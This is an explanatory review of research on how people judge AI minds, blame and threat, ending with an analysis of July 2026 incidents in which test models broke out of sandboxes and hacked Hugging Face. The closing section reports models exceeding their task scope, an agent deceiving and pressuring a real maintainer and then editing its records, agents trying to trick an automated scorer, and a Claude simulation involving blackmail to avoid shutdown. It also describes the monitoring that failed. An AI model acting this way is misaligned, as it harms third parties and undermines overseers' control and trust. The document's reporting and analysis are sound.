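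Both halves of the dilemma are uncertain. Joo's experiments showed that the evidence that a human-like AI shields its company is weak. The drop in outrage is much better supported, but the studies did not track whether it led to fewer complaints, boycotts or lawsuits.

People can also attribute the motive to the humans behind an AI system rather than to the system itself. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), when an AI system justified its decision with a discriminatory explanation, participants blamed its developer and its user more, but not the AI. The study of sexist programmers is consistent with this.

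This matters more now that a system can write out its reasons, which SigmaEvalu8 could not do with its star ratings. But nobody appears to have repeated the AeonTech experiments with a current chatbot as the recruiter. A closely related paper, *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026), studied bias in generated pictures and how users respond to it.

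Blame does not require a motive either. In the Path Model of Blame, people also blame a party that could and should have prevented a harm it did not intend. AeonTech received many applications from women and hired almost none of them, so it could have found the problem by counting. A person could be certain that SigmaEvalu8 had nothing against women and still blame AeonTech heavily for never checking the algorithm's ratings. Participants in the eight studies were not asked whether AeonTech had been careless.

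## An assistant described as autonomous or sentient: perceived threat and support for bans

People judged the hiring algorithm after it had already turned women away. They also have opinions about AI systems that have harmed nobody, and these opinions matter for regulation because a ban is meant to stop a technology before it does damage. If people feel more threatened by AI when they see a mind in it, and if feeling threatened makes them want bans, then how companies and journalists describe AI could affect policy. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested both effects in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*.

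In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant described as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

### What people read about Corion

The researchers based the descriptions partly on three pilot studies with 374 other people. Asked to define the two words, people associated autonomy with independence, freedom and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. When they ranked the abilities that belong to each, free will appeared in both rankings. Ordinary ideas of autonomy and sentience therefore overlap, which makes it hard to vary one without the other.

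In every version, Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and "acts completely independently from others in the world". When a breeze cools the room, it switches itself on, abandons its calculations and reads about wind and heat instead. The Corion without autonomy "cannot turn themselves on ever" and stays off until someone needs a calculation. The sentient Corion feels "intense pleasure" at the breeze and stays in a good mood long afterwards, while the Corion without sentience feels nothing.

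All participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. This story may have lowered the threat ratings in every group, because it makes Corion look more like a victim than a danger.

The researchers measured perceived threat by asking participants how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with three statements, including "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". Three more statements measured support for bans. One endorsed a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and another concerned a ban on developing sentience in AI. All six were about AI in general, so Corion could affect the answers only if participants generalised from that one assistant to AI as a whole.

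Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, such as those to jobs or lives, from symbolic ones, such as those to human values or to the idea that humans are unique. The statements about harm do not separate the two, and no measure covered malice. A person can expect AI to harm future generations through accidents, unemployment or misuse without thinking that it wants to hurt anyone.

### The four experiments

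The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only whether Corion was described as autonomous. Participants rated the autonomous version's autonomy at 75 out of 100 and the other version's at 12, so the description worked. Those who read about the autonomous version saw AI as more harmful, by about half a point on the seven-point scale (d = 0.28). Their support for bans was about a quarter of a point higher (d = 0.12), which could easily be chance.

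The second experiment, with 256 people, varied only sentience, which increased both perceived harm (d = 0.32) and support for bans (d = 0.30). On these figures, sentience seems at least as threatening as autonomy. But participants were not told whether Corion was autonomous, and they rated the sentient version's autonomy 37 points higher than the other version's. Some of the threat they perceived may therefore have come from the autonomy they assumed.

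In the last two experiments, every participant was told about both qualities. The third experiment used the labels "autonomy" and "sentience". The fourth left the labels out, in case they clashed with people's existing idea of sentience, and had about twice as many participants. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which for the last two experiments are converted from the reported test statistics.

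| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy on perceived harm | Autonomy on support for bans | Sentience on perceived harm | Sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not reliable | not varied | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | not varied | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | not reliable | not reliable | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | not reliable | not reliable | not reliable |

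Once people knew whether Corion was autonomous, its sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and did not change it in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the results differed because news about AI had changed after ChatGPT appeared, or because the labels in the third experiment confused people, but removing the labels did not bring the original effect back. Chance may explain much of the inconsistency, since the second experiment was small and the drop in the third was only just reliable.

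Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments, but the effect was smaller in larger samples. The average effect, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.16, below the usual threshold for a small effect. For sentience it is at most 0.08. The gap is narrow, but the researchers conclude from this pattern that autonomy is more threatening than sentience.

Describing Corion as autonomous did slightly more to make AI seem dangerous than describing it as sentient did. The meta-analysis, which combined the four experiments, found a larger overall effect for sentience (0.90, against 0.70 for autonomy), but it pooled seven outcomes, and perceived harm was only one of them. Three others were ratings of Corion's own mind, autonomy and sentience. The descriptions changed these ratings far more than they changed opinions of AI in general, and describing Corion as sentient made it seem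 to have much more of a mind.

The autonomous Corion also made people more protective of AI. In the first experiment, participants who read about it agreed more with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", and this effect (d = 0.44) was larger than the effect on perceived harm. They also thought Corion itself was more able to feel. Typecasting predicts that a moral agent will seem less able to feel, but the theory doesn't clearly apply here, because Corion had done nothing good or bad.

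These experiments suggest that seeing more of a mind in one AI makes people feel somewhat more threatened by AI in general, but does little to increase their support for bans. The descriptions ranged from a machine that can't switch itself on to one that acts completely independently. Most real assistants fall between these extremes, so an ordinary product description probably has an even smaller effect.

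### A friendly voice

Making an AI seem human can also lead people to see it as less of a risk. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a study led by Andrew Chen at the University of Kansas, published in October 2026. The team analysed survey answers from 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa. Those who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less of a security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was linked to perceived risk only through enjoyment. Perceived risk fell faster as people became more comfortable.

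According to Chen, users can't easily judge what a system does with their data, so they go by how it makes them feel. Liao and Sundar's finding that a health assistant's false answers were more believable in a conversational style fits this account. But the Kansas study was not an experiment, and people may describe their assistant as more human because they already like it. The study also surveyed only users, and people who find a talking speaker unsettling are less likely to own one.

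The two studies measured concern about different dangers. Someone can stop worrying about what a smart speaker records and still think that AI may harm future generations. The studies also varied different human qualities. A pleasant voice makes a device enjoyable to interact with, whereas the autonomous Corion drops its assigned work to do something else. People may find a machine reassuring when it seems friendly and threatening when it seems hard to control, although no experiment here has compared these effects directly.

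How much people use AI may matter as well. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed the public about AI that could have experiences of its own. People who used generative AI more were less likely to think such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems, and more likely to think they would behave more morally. This is a correlation too, and people who distrust AI presumably use it less.

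### Do people expect smarter machines to be better behaved?

Intelligence is another part of what people mean by a mind. Some AI safety researchers defend the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, so making it smarter does not by itself make it kinder. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) examined whether ordinary people think this way, using nine studies with 3,895 people recruited in Britain.

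In the first pilot study, 331 people read either that experts expected AI to surpass human intelligence or that experts expected it never to come close. In the second, 374 people read about an imaginary system called OmegaAI. Some read that it had identified a promising vaccine, and others that it had produced nonsense.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Moral | Trustworthy | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
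| AI will not match human intelligence | 2.57 | 3.26 | 4.05 |
| AI will surpass human intelligence | 3.20 | 3.80 | 5.08 |
| OmegaAI fails at the vaccine | 2.72 | 3.10 | 4.39 |
| OmegaAI finds a promising vaccine | 3.65 | 4.63 | 4.07 |

In both studies, people expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral and trusted it more, though they still rated its morality below 4, the middle of the scale. They also saw more danger in AI that would surpass humans, but slightly less in AI that had found a vaccine. Because the vaccine is a benefit as well as a sign of intelligence, the researchers left it out of later studies.

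A smarter system might know more about right and wrong without caring more about it, so Myers and Everett later separated moral understanding from moral motivation, meaning concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. In one study, 362 people read about a breakthrough that greatly increased the intelligence of either OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Participants expected both to become more motivated to act morally, with a larger increase for OmegaAI (d = 1.07) than for Tom (d = 0.56). They saw Tom as more dangerous than before (d = 0.29) and OmegaAI as slightly less dangerous (d = 0.17), although the evidence for the change in OmegaAI was weak.

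The result for danger depended on how the researchers asked. In the final study, 365 participants said directly how the upgrade would change the AI, instead of rating it before and after. They expected it to become both more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46). These answers are compatible, because a more capable system could do more damage even if people think it is less likely to intend harm.

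Myers and Everett suggest that people imagine an immoral human as cruel but an immoral AI as unable to understand right and wrong. That would explain why a clever Tom worried participants more than a stupid one did. It also resembles the view of the observer who called the painkiller chatbot broken. But participants were not asked in any of the studies whether OmegaAI might be malicious, so this remains a guess about what they had in mind.

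If people fear an AI mainly when they think it wants to hurt them, they may underestimate systems that are dangerous for other reasons. Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable models currently tend to match human moral judgements better, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. On their account, someone who expects a smarter model to behave better may be correct but mistaken about the cause, and may see less need for the safety work that produces the better behaviour.

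### Perceived risk and support for regulation

Perceived risk is much more closely linked to support for regulation in surveys than in the Corion experiments. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28 out of 7. After adjustment for country, age, education and other characteristics, agreement was 0.63 points higher among people who saw AI as a high risk than among those who saw it as a low risk.

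That gap is about as large as the 0.66-point gap between people with high and low education. But people in the middle of the risk scale supported regulation slightly less than those who saw little risk, perhaps because some of them had no strong opinion about AI.

Respondents also chose between pairs of imaginary policies whose features varied at random. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first, and this preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or its effects on society as unpredictable. Because Lundgren and Tallberg randomised only the policies, they can conclude that emphasising safety made people more likely to choose a policy, but not that seeing AI as risky strengthened this preference.

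*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link still in a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. Its questions about harm and bans closely resemble those in the Corion experiments. People who saw more risk were much more likely to support banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI (perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with average support for the three bans). The link remained strong after adjustment for demographics and trust in governments, companies and AI.

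Perceived risk may cause some of this support. But a person who dislikes AI for any reason is likely to agree both that it is harmful and that governments should ban it, and someone who already favours a ban may look for harms to justify it. Bullock and colleagues asked about risk and bans in the same questionnaire, on the same agreement scale, so they can't separate these explanations.

The Corion experiments changed perceived harm by random assignment, but not by enough to show whether it increases support for bans. In the first experiment, perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.51. If that correlation were entirely due to perceived harm increasing support for bans, the rise of 0.28 in perceived harm should have increased support by about 0.28 × 0.51, or 0.14. The observed rise was 0.12, which is almost the same but too small for an experiment with 254 people to distinguish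 from chance. In the fourth experiment, the expected rise was only about 0.06, which would probably be too small to detect even with 1,451 people. Feeling threatened may therefore increase support for bans a good deal, even though describing one assistant as autonomous doesn't threaten people enough for these experiments to detect the effect.

A stronger test would need to change people's sense of risk much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard University that seems to have done this. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and people also gave the issue higher priority. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the analysis compares answers from before and after the event, so part of the change may reflect what people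 thought the organisers wanted to hear. People can also want the world to prioritise a risk without wanting a ban.

Even people who feel threatened may not ask for new laws if they think the existing ones are good enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that opinions about whether current European Union rules were appropriate were among the best predictors of support for legal requirements. The bans in the Corion experiments were also a poor match for the assistant people had read about, since AI-enhanced humans have little to do with office software that switches itself on. Someone alarmed by Corion might want a law requiring an off switch that it can't override rather than a global ban.

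## News about AI written with and without human-like language

Few people will ever read about an assistant like Corion. Most are more likely to read news stories and company announcements, which often describe AI systems as thinking, deciding or lying. Critics say these words are inaccurate, because software does none of these things, and that they give readers beliefs about AI that a plainer description would not. Experiments on readers can test whether the words change beliefs, but they can't settle what software does.

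### What the critics object to

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to saying that a chatbot "lied" because the word implies that it understood the conversation and chose to mislead. They also object to phrases such as "ChatGPT helps the students" because presenting the software as the actor hides the responsibility of the people who build and use it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had already made a similar criticism in 1976, of researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

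Inie, Zukerman and Bender made the case at greater length in the journal *First Monday* in 2026. *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing ‘AI’”* (Glessmer, 2026) lists the four risks they describe. People may trust a system too much, assume that software that writes well also gives good medical advice, or lose track of who is accountable when a system causes harm. Some groups, such as elderly people, may also be easier to deceive. The three researchers suggest replacements for many common phrases, such as "probabilistic automation" for "artificial intelligence".

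Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that when a law refers to a decision that AI "makes", it blurs the difference between the software's output and a person's or institution's choice to act on it. Brookings recommends that lawmakers use "decide" only for people and institutions.

Plainer words can also carry assumptions. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes a 2023 newspaper article that said ChatGPT "can lie", and replies that such systems either provide efficient outputs or malfunction. But "malfunction" is one explanation of what went wrong, the same one given by the observer who called the painkiller chatbot broken, and it could mislead readers too.

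Downes (2026) doubts that human-like language does much harm. He points out that people also talk this way about pets, appliances and the weather, and asks whether it really fools us.

### The same articles in two versions

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*. Between January and May 2026, they surveyed 900 people in the United States who had no background in computer science or AI. They analysed answers from the 815 who got at least seven of nine reading-comprehension questions right.

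Most participants read three articles, seven or eight pages in total, which the researchers had adapted from published news stories, company announcements and explainers. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. Each article had two versions. For the plain version, the researchers replaced verbs that suggest a human mind and rewrote sentences to describe people using the software instead of the software acting by itself. The end of one sentence about language models shows the difference.

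| Human-like version | Plain version |
|---|---|
| "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" | "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" |

A fifth group, of 97 people, read warnings of catastrophe instead. One text compared AI with nuclear weapons. Another reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. In the third, the AI company Anthropic described a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down.

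All participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by how responsible they were for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also gave their views on whether humans could lose control of AI, how much safety testing can achieve, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society.

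### Wording made little difference

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results would be if the wording had an effect with how likely they would be if it had none. A factor of 7 for no effect means the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference. The researchers treated factors below 3 as inconclusive and those above 10 as strong evidence.

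The table averages the articles on language models and recommendation systems. The last three rows use five-step answer scales.

| Average change after reading | Human-like articles | Plain articles | Bayes factor for no effect of wording | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's rank for responsibility (1 = most, 3 = least) | +0.01 | +0.02 | 7.3 | −0.07 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | 7.1 | −0.14 |
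| Testing can make AI safe | +0.17 | +0.20 | 8.0 | −0.32 |
| AI is good for society | +0.12 | +0.09 | 8.2 | −0.40 |

Opinions changed by almost the same amount whichever version people had read. The study measured thirteen outcomes, including several about jobs. For twelve, the evidence favoured no effect of wording, though never strongly. The evidence was inconclusive for the other, opinions on whether AI will soon be as good as human teachers.

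The subject of the articles seems to have mattered more than their wording. Agreement that humans could lose control fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. It probably fell in every group because participants first judged fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and after reading judged more extreme ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. But both groups judged the same statements, so the difference between them must come from what they read or from chance. The articles on language models discussed the difficulty of controlling future systems, while those on recommendation systems mostly discussed shopping and films.

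### What the warnings changed

The warnings made people more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. They also made people less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Confidence in testing rose slightly in the other groups, so the warnings lowered it by about half a point relative to those groups. Unlike the audience at the Harvard talk on existential risk, the participants had not chosen to hear about the dangers of AI. They may still have guessed what the texts were meant to make them think, and they answered soon after reading, so the change may not have lasted.

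The warnings hardly changed how people ranked responsibility. The evidence favoured no change for users (4.8) and for developers and deployers (3.3), and was inconclusive for the AI. This is understandable, because the questions were about false information, careless mistakes and people who misused AI. Reading that an AI might resist being shut down adds nothing to what people know about who is at fault for, say, wrong opening hours.

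Hou and colleagues also found the evidence on loss of control inconclusive, but here they compared the warned group only with its own earlier answers. Because the later statements were harder to agree with, the other groups are a better comparison. Agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points in those groups but by only 0.14 in the warned group, so the warnings probably did make people more worried about losing control.

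The warned group also described AI in more human terms after reading the warnings (Bayes factor 2,671). Before and after reading, participants wrote a few sentences about a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the phrases that described AI in human terms. However, the second picture was different from the first and may have led people to use more of these phrases regardless of what they had read.

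If the warnings did cause the increase, people were probably not just copying the style of what they had read. There was strong evidence (18) that the human-like articles on language models did not lead people to write in more human terms than the plain ones did. The evidence for recommendation systems was inconclusive. Bender and Inie argue that people learn patterns of language from each other, but learning them may take more than three articles.

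The warnings differed from the other articles in both content and wording. They described AI systems that deceive, seek power and blackmail, and the researchers kept this language. Testing a version of the Claude story that described the same events without words such as "blackmail" would show how much the reaction depended on the wording.

### What the null result leaves open

The experiment is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. Hou and colleagues treated half a point on the five-step scales as a small but meaningful effect, and assumed in their analysis that any effect of wording would be roughly that size. Yet even the warnings changed people's views of AI's effect on society by only 0.40 points. If the true effect of wording is much smaller than half a point, the results may fit no effect better than the assumed one, so the Bayes factor can favour no effect even when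 there is a slight one.

The researchers compared the two versions on 13 outcomes for each technology. Of these 26 comparisons, 17 favoured no effect and 9 were inconclusive. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the expected effect halved, only 5 favoured no effect and 21 were inconclusive.

A small effect could still matter if people read the same wording every day for years, but a single session can't test this. The wording may also have already had much of its effect on the participants, since 89 per cent had used a chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other causes of anthropomorphism, including a system's own use of natural language. If chatbots seem human because people talk with them, editing news articles will not change much.

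The plain articles also kept the term "artificial intelligence", which Bender and Inie think may be especially misleading. The experiment therefore tested the effect of reducing human-like language, not removing it entirely.

The edited articles also did not attribute hostile motives to AI. In the human-like versions, models think, struggle and "have an epiphany", but they don't lie to or threaten anyone. The closest these versions come is a mention of stopping a hypothetical superintelligence "from going rogue", which the plain version replaced with a phrase about reliable outcomes. Participants were not asked whether AI has a mind or could want to hurt people. Telling users that a chatbot is manipulative did change some users' beliefs about its motives, so a headline that accuses a chatbot of lying might affect those beliefs more than an article that says a chatbot thinks.

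### Trust in a product

An earlier experiment was about trust, the critics' other main concern. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people short descriptions of sixteen invented products, such as a tutoring app and an online tool for diagnosing skin problems. The products came in pairs of the same type, one with a human-like description and the other with a plain one, assigned at random. Participants chose which product they trusted more.

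When participants thought of themselves as users, they chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times (51 per cent to 49). If we treat every choice as independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so human-like wording can't have had much overall effect on these choices. The result was almost the same when they chose the product they thought would give its users better output.

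The exceptions were personal assistants and systems that recommend hobbies or investments, for which people preferred human-like descriptions. In the first of the two studies, these descriptions used words for thinking, such as "know" and "believe". In the second, descriptions of the same products used verbs of independent action, such as "monitor" and "choose", and people still preferred them, though less strongly. This suggests that the type of product mattered more than the type of wording. Some of the exceptions may also be due to chance, because there were so many separate comparisons.

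The method may have hidden an effect on trust. Participants had to choose between two different products, and many explained their choice by what was at stake if the product failed. One participant, for example, trusted AI more to transport goods than to transport people. Such reasons could easily outweigh a few words in the description. Participants who distrusted both products could say so only in an optional comment.

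### Blame in the story itself

Researchers have found clearer effects on responsibility when they varied the wording of the story that people were judging. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) used a case much like the painkiller example, in which a system called "Dr. AI" gives patients dangerous health advice. Some participants read a version that described Dr. AI as acting by itself, and others read one that described it as an instrument. Participants held the company less responsible when Dr. AI acted by itself, which is the effect on accountability that Bender and Inie worry about.

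*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports a related result in a case where the AI did no harm. Participants gave an AI more responsibility for a work of art when the story described the AI as an artist than when it described the AI as a human artist's tool. The two descriptions gave the AI different roles, so the effect may not come from the choice of verbs.

Hou and colleagues' participants, by contrast, read articles about AI in general and then judged unrelated incidents, which were worded the same way for everyone. The articles' language could affect those judgments only if participants carried an impression from the articles over to a restaurant's chatbot, and the Corion experiments suggest that this doesn't happen easily. A reporter who writes that a chatbot "decided" to give a patient dangerous advice may therefore affect how readers judge the company in that story, even if the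 word doesn't change their general view of AI.

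## The OpenAI models that broke into another company, July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information for their task. Reporters had to choose which verbs to use for a real case. By early August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had reported similar events.

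Many headlines called the models "rogue", and some experts replied that the models had only done what people asked. Three claims are easy to confuse in this dispute, though any of them could be true without the others: that the models acted without instruction, that they wanted to harm someone, and that they, rather than OpenAI, are to blame.

### The subject of the sentence

OpenAI (2026) announced the break-in under a title in which it and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident", which does not mention an intruder. In the text, the models are the subject of most sentences about the break-in. OpenAI wrote that they were "hyperfocused" on a solution to the test and went to "extreme lengths", but it did not use the word "rogue". The company is the subject when it describes the repairs and explains that it ran the test without the filters that normally keep its models from risky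 hacking.

Reporters used the word "rogue", and some attributed it to OpenAI. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that mentions only "a significant security incident". The Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) opens with a system that "breaks free of human control and acts on its own". It mentions the people who decided to switch off some of the safeguards much further down, in a passage about sceptics who thought the outcome unsurprising.

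A frightening account of the break-in doesn't necessarily hurt OpenAI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that when the company talks about how dangerous its models are, investors take it as a sign that the models are powerful.

Other outlets treated the same event as an accident, as in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). This headline still blames the models but presents the hack as unintended, which is odd because they had worked at the break-in for days. If anyone made a mistake, it was OpenAI, which had thought its test environment was secure. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, attributes the attack to the company rather than to its models. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face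 breach* (2026) focused on what the company had known.

The Washington Post combined both approaches in a long article in August. It described "misbehaving bots" that had been "colluding on how to cheat", but its first sentence was about OpenAI employees who failed to notice. The article ran under at least two headlines, *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* in The Washington Post (2026) and *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

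The image of a cage fits OpenAI's case better than the others. In *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, Chan (2026) says that Anthropic itself disclosed an escape. But in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic denies that Claude deliberately tried to escape. Claude reached the internet through a connection that Anthropic and a contractor had left open by mistake. AISI gave its models internet access on purpose.

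These choices could affect whom readers blame, as the wording of the "Dr. AI" story did in Petersen and Almor's experiment. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with the coverage of July 2026. It would be a harder test because most of these articles describe the models as in charge in one paragraph and the company as in charge in the next.

### Whether the models did what they were told

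Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected most directly to the word "rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She thought the word could hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible. The columnist Page (2026) had a similar doubt in *AI bots are busting loose*, because OpenAI's agent seemed to have done only what it was designed to do.

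Marius Hobbhahn took the other side in the same Scientific American article. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, pointed out that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen routes that nobody had authorised.

The answer differs between the three organisations, but all of them had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and none had live monitoring that could have caught the problem in time.

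| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Break into test software by one specified route | Break into a made-up company's system and find hidden information | Solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models got around the block | Open by mistake, though the instructions denied it | Open on purpose |
| Did the models recognise that they had gone beyond the test? | Many did and carried on; some refused | Mostly not; one model carried on after recognising a real target, and another stopped | Unclear |

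Mitchell's description fits Anthropic's incidents best. Anthropic had told Claude that everything around it was a simulation and had set no limits on where it could look. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. It saw no evidence in those six that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own.

Mitchell's description fits OpenAI's incident less well. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research groups METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the instructions had allowed only one way of solving each task, and that the models took part in the attack although they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. Mitchell made her remark almost three weeks before these findings came out.

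AISI's case falls in between. Agents took 19 actions outside the test in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by inventing several people and using them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), nobody had told the agent either to deceive anyone or not to. In some runs, faulty instructions also led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits.

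The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents went beyond the test even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. The model also mattered, since 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. If Mythos 5 had simply been carrying out its instructions, it would have gone beyond the test in far more than about a fifth of its runs.

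People gave the models their goals, but in OpenAI's case and AISI's they did not choose the targets or the methods. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The word "human" matters because some agents were acting on requests from other agents. One agent hesitated to attack a real company, then went ahead when another posted something the first took for permission.

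The models that attacked Hugging Face are therefore more like Carro and Lagnado's AI that chose to rob a bank than the one that followed orders. The difference is that OpenAI had asked the models to practise breaking into computer systems.

### Whether they wanted to harm anyone

Malice requires knowledge of the harm as well as a desire for it, and there is some evidence that the models knew their acts could do harm. They wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI published excerpts in which agents described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" or expressed concern about damage to real systems.

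There is almost no evidence that the agents wanted to do damage. In a summary of the independent investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also became less interested in Hugging Face when they found little there that helped with the scorer, although activity would have fallen anyway because many of the runs had ended by then.

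Someone who wants to hurt a company would have no reason to stop when its files prove useless. The models behaved more like a burglar who smashes a window to reach the jewellery. He breaks it deliberately, knowing it belongs to someone, but would be just as happy to find the door open. Participants in the fertiliser experiments saw Jarvis similarly, but OpenAI's models went further because breaking in was part of their plan, not a side effect.

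The evidence about motives is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences what it does. Wijk and colleagues also had only six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their picture of the agents' motives may therefore be too charitable.

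AISI's report better supports the word "deception". When someone challenged it, the agent that had invented people to pressure a maintainer also edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI describes the deceit as a by-product of pursuing the task, and it isn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its deceit was closer to bluffing in a game than to fraud, though the messages would have looked the same to the maintainer.

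Few writers on the incidents considered malice. One exception is Jungco, who concludes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that AISI's findings do not show that the agents companies use are inherently malicious. That is correct, but AISI did not test for malice and studied the models in an unusual configuration.

### Whether to blame the models or the company

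The Path Model of Blame focuses on what OpenAI had a duty to prevent and could have prevented. By its own account in August, OpenAI could have prevented a good deal. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication and internet use in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious it was. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

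The test itself also made an incident more likely. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public product, the models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

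*For years, they worried AI might break free* (De Vynck, Tiku and Duncan, 2026) quotes Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security company, comparing OpenAI to someone who lights a cigarette next to jet fuel and then blames the fuel. It also quotes Stella Biderman, who directs the research institute EleutherAI and thinks companies should run such tests on computers with no outside connection. Saxe's comparison is fair to the company but understates what the models contributed, because they looked for a way out of the test environment.

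Hobbhahn's argument partly excuses the developers. He says they have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to train this behaviour out of their models and still haven't managed it. But a company that can't yet train a model to respect limits has even more reason to contain it. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, also warned against assuming that people can't control powerful systems.

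None of this requires deciding whether a model can deserve blame. Even if it can, the company is no less at fault. Participants in the bank experiments reasoned this way when they blamed both the AI and its developer heavily.

Describing a model's mind can shift blame away from the model. Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed" it was in a simulation, which leaves the fault with those who had misinformed it. The company accepted much of that fault, writing that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It also thought one of its models, Mythos 5, had fallen short. Early in its run, that model noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026.

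### Danger without malice

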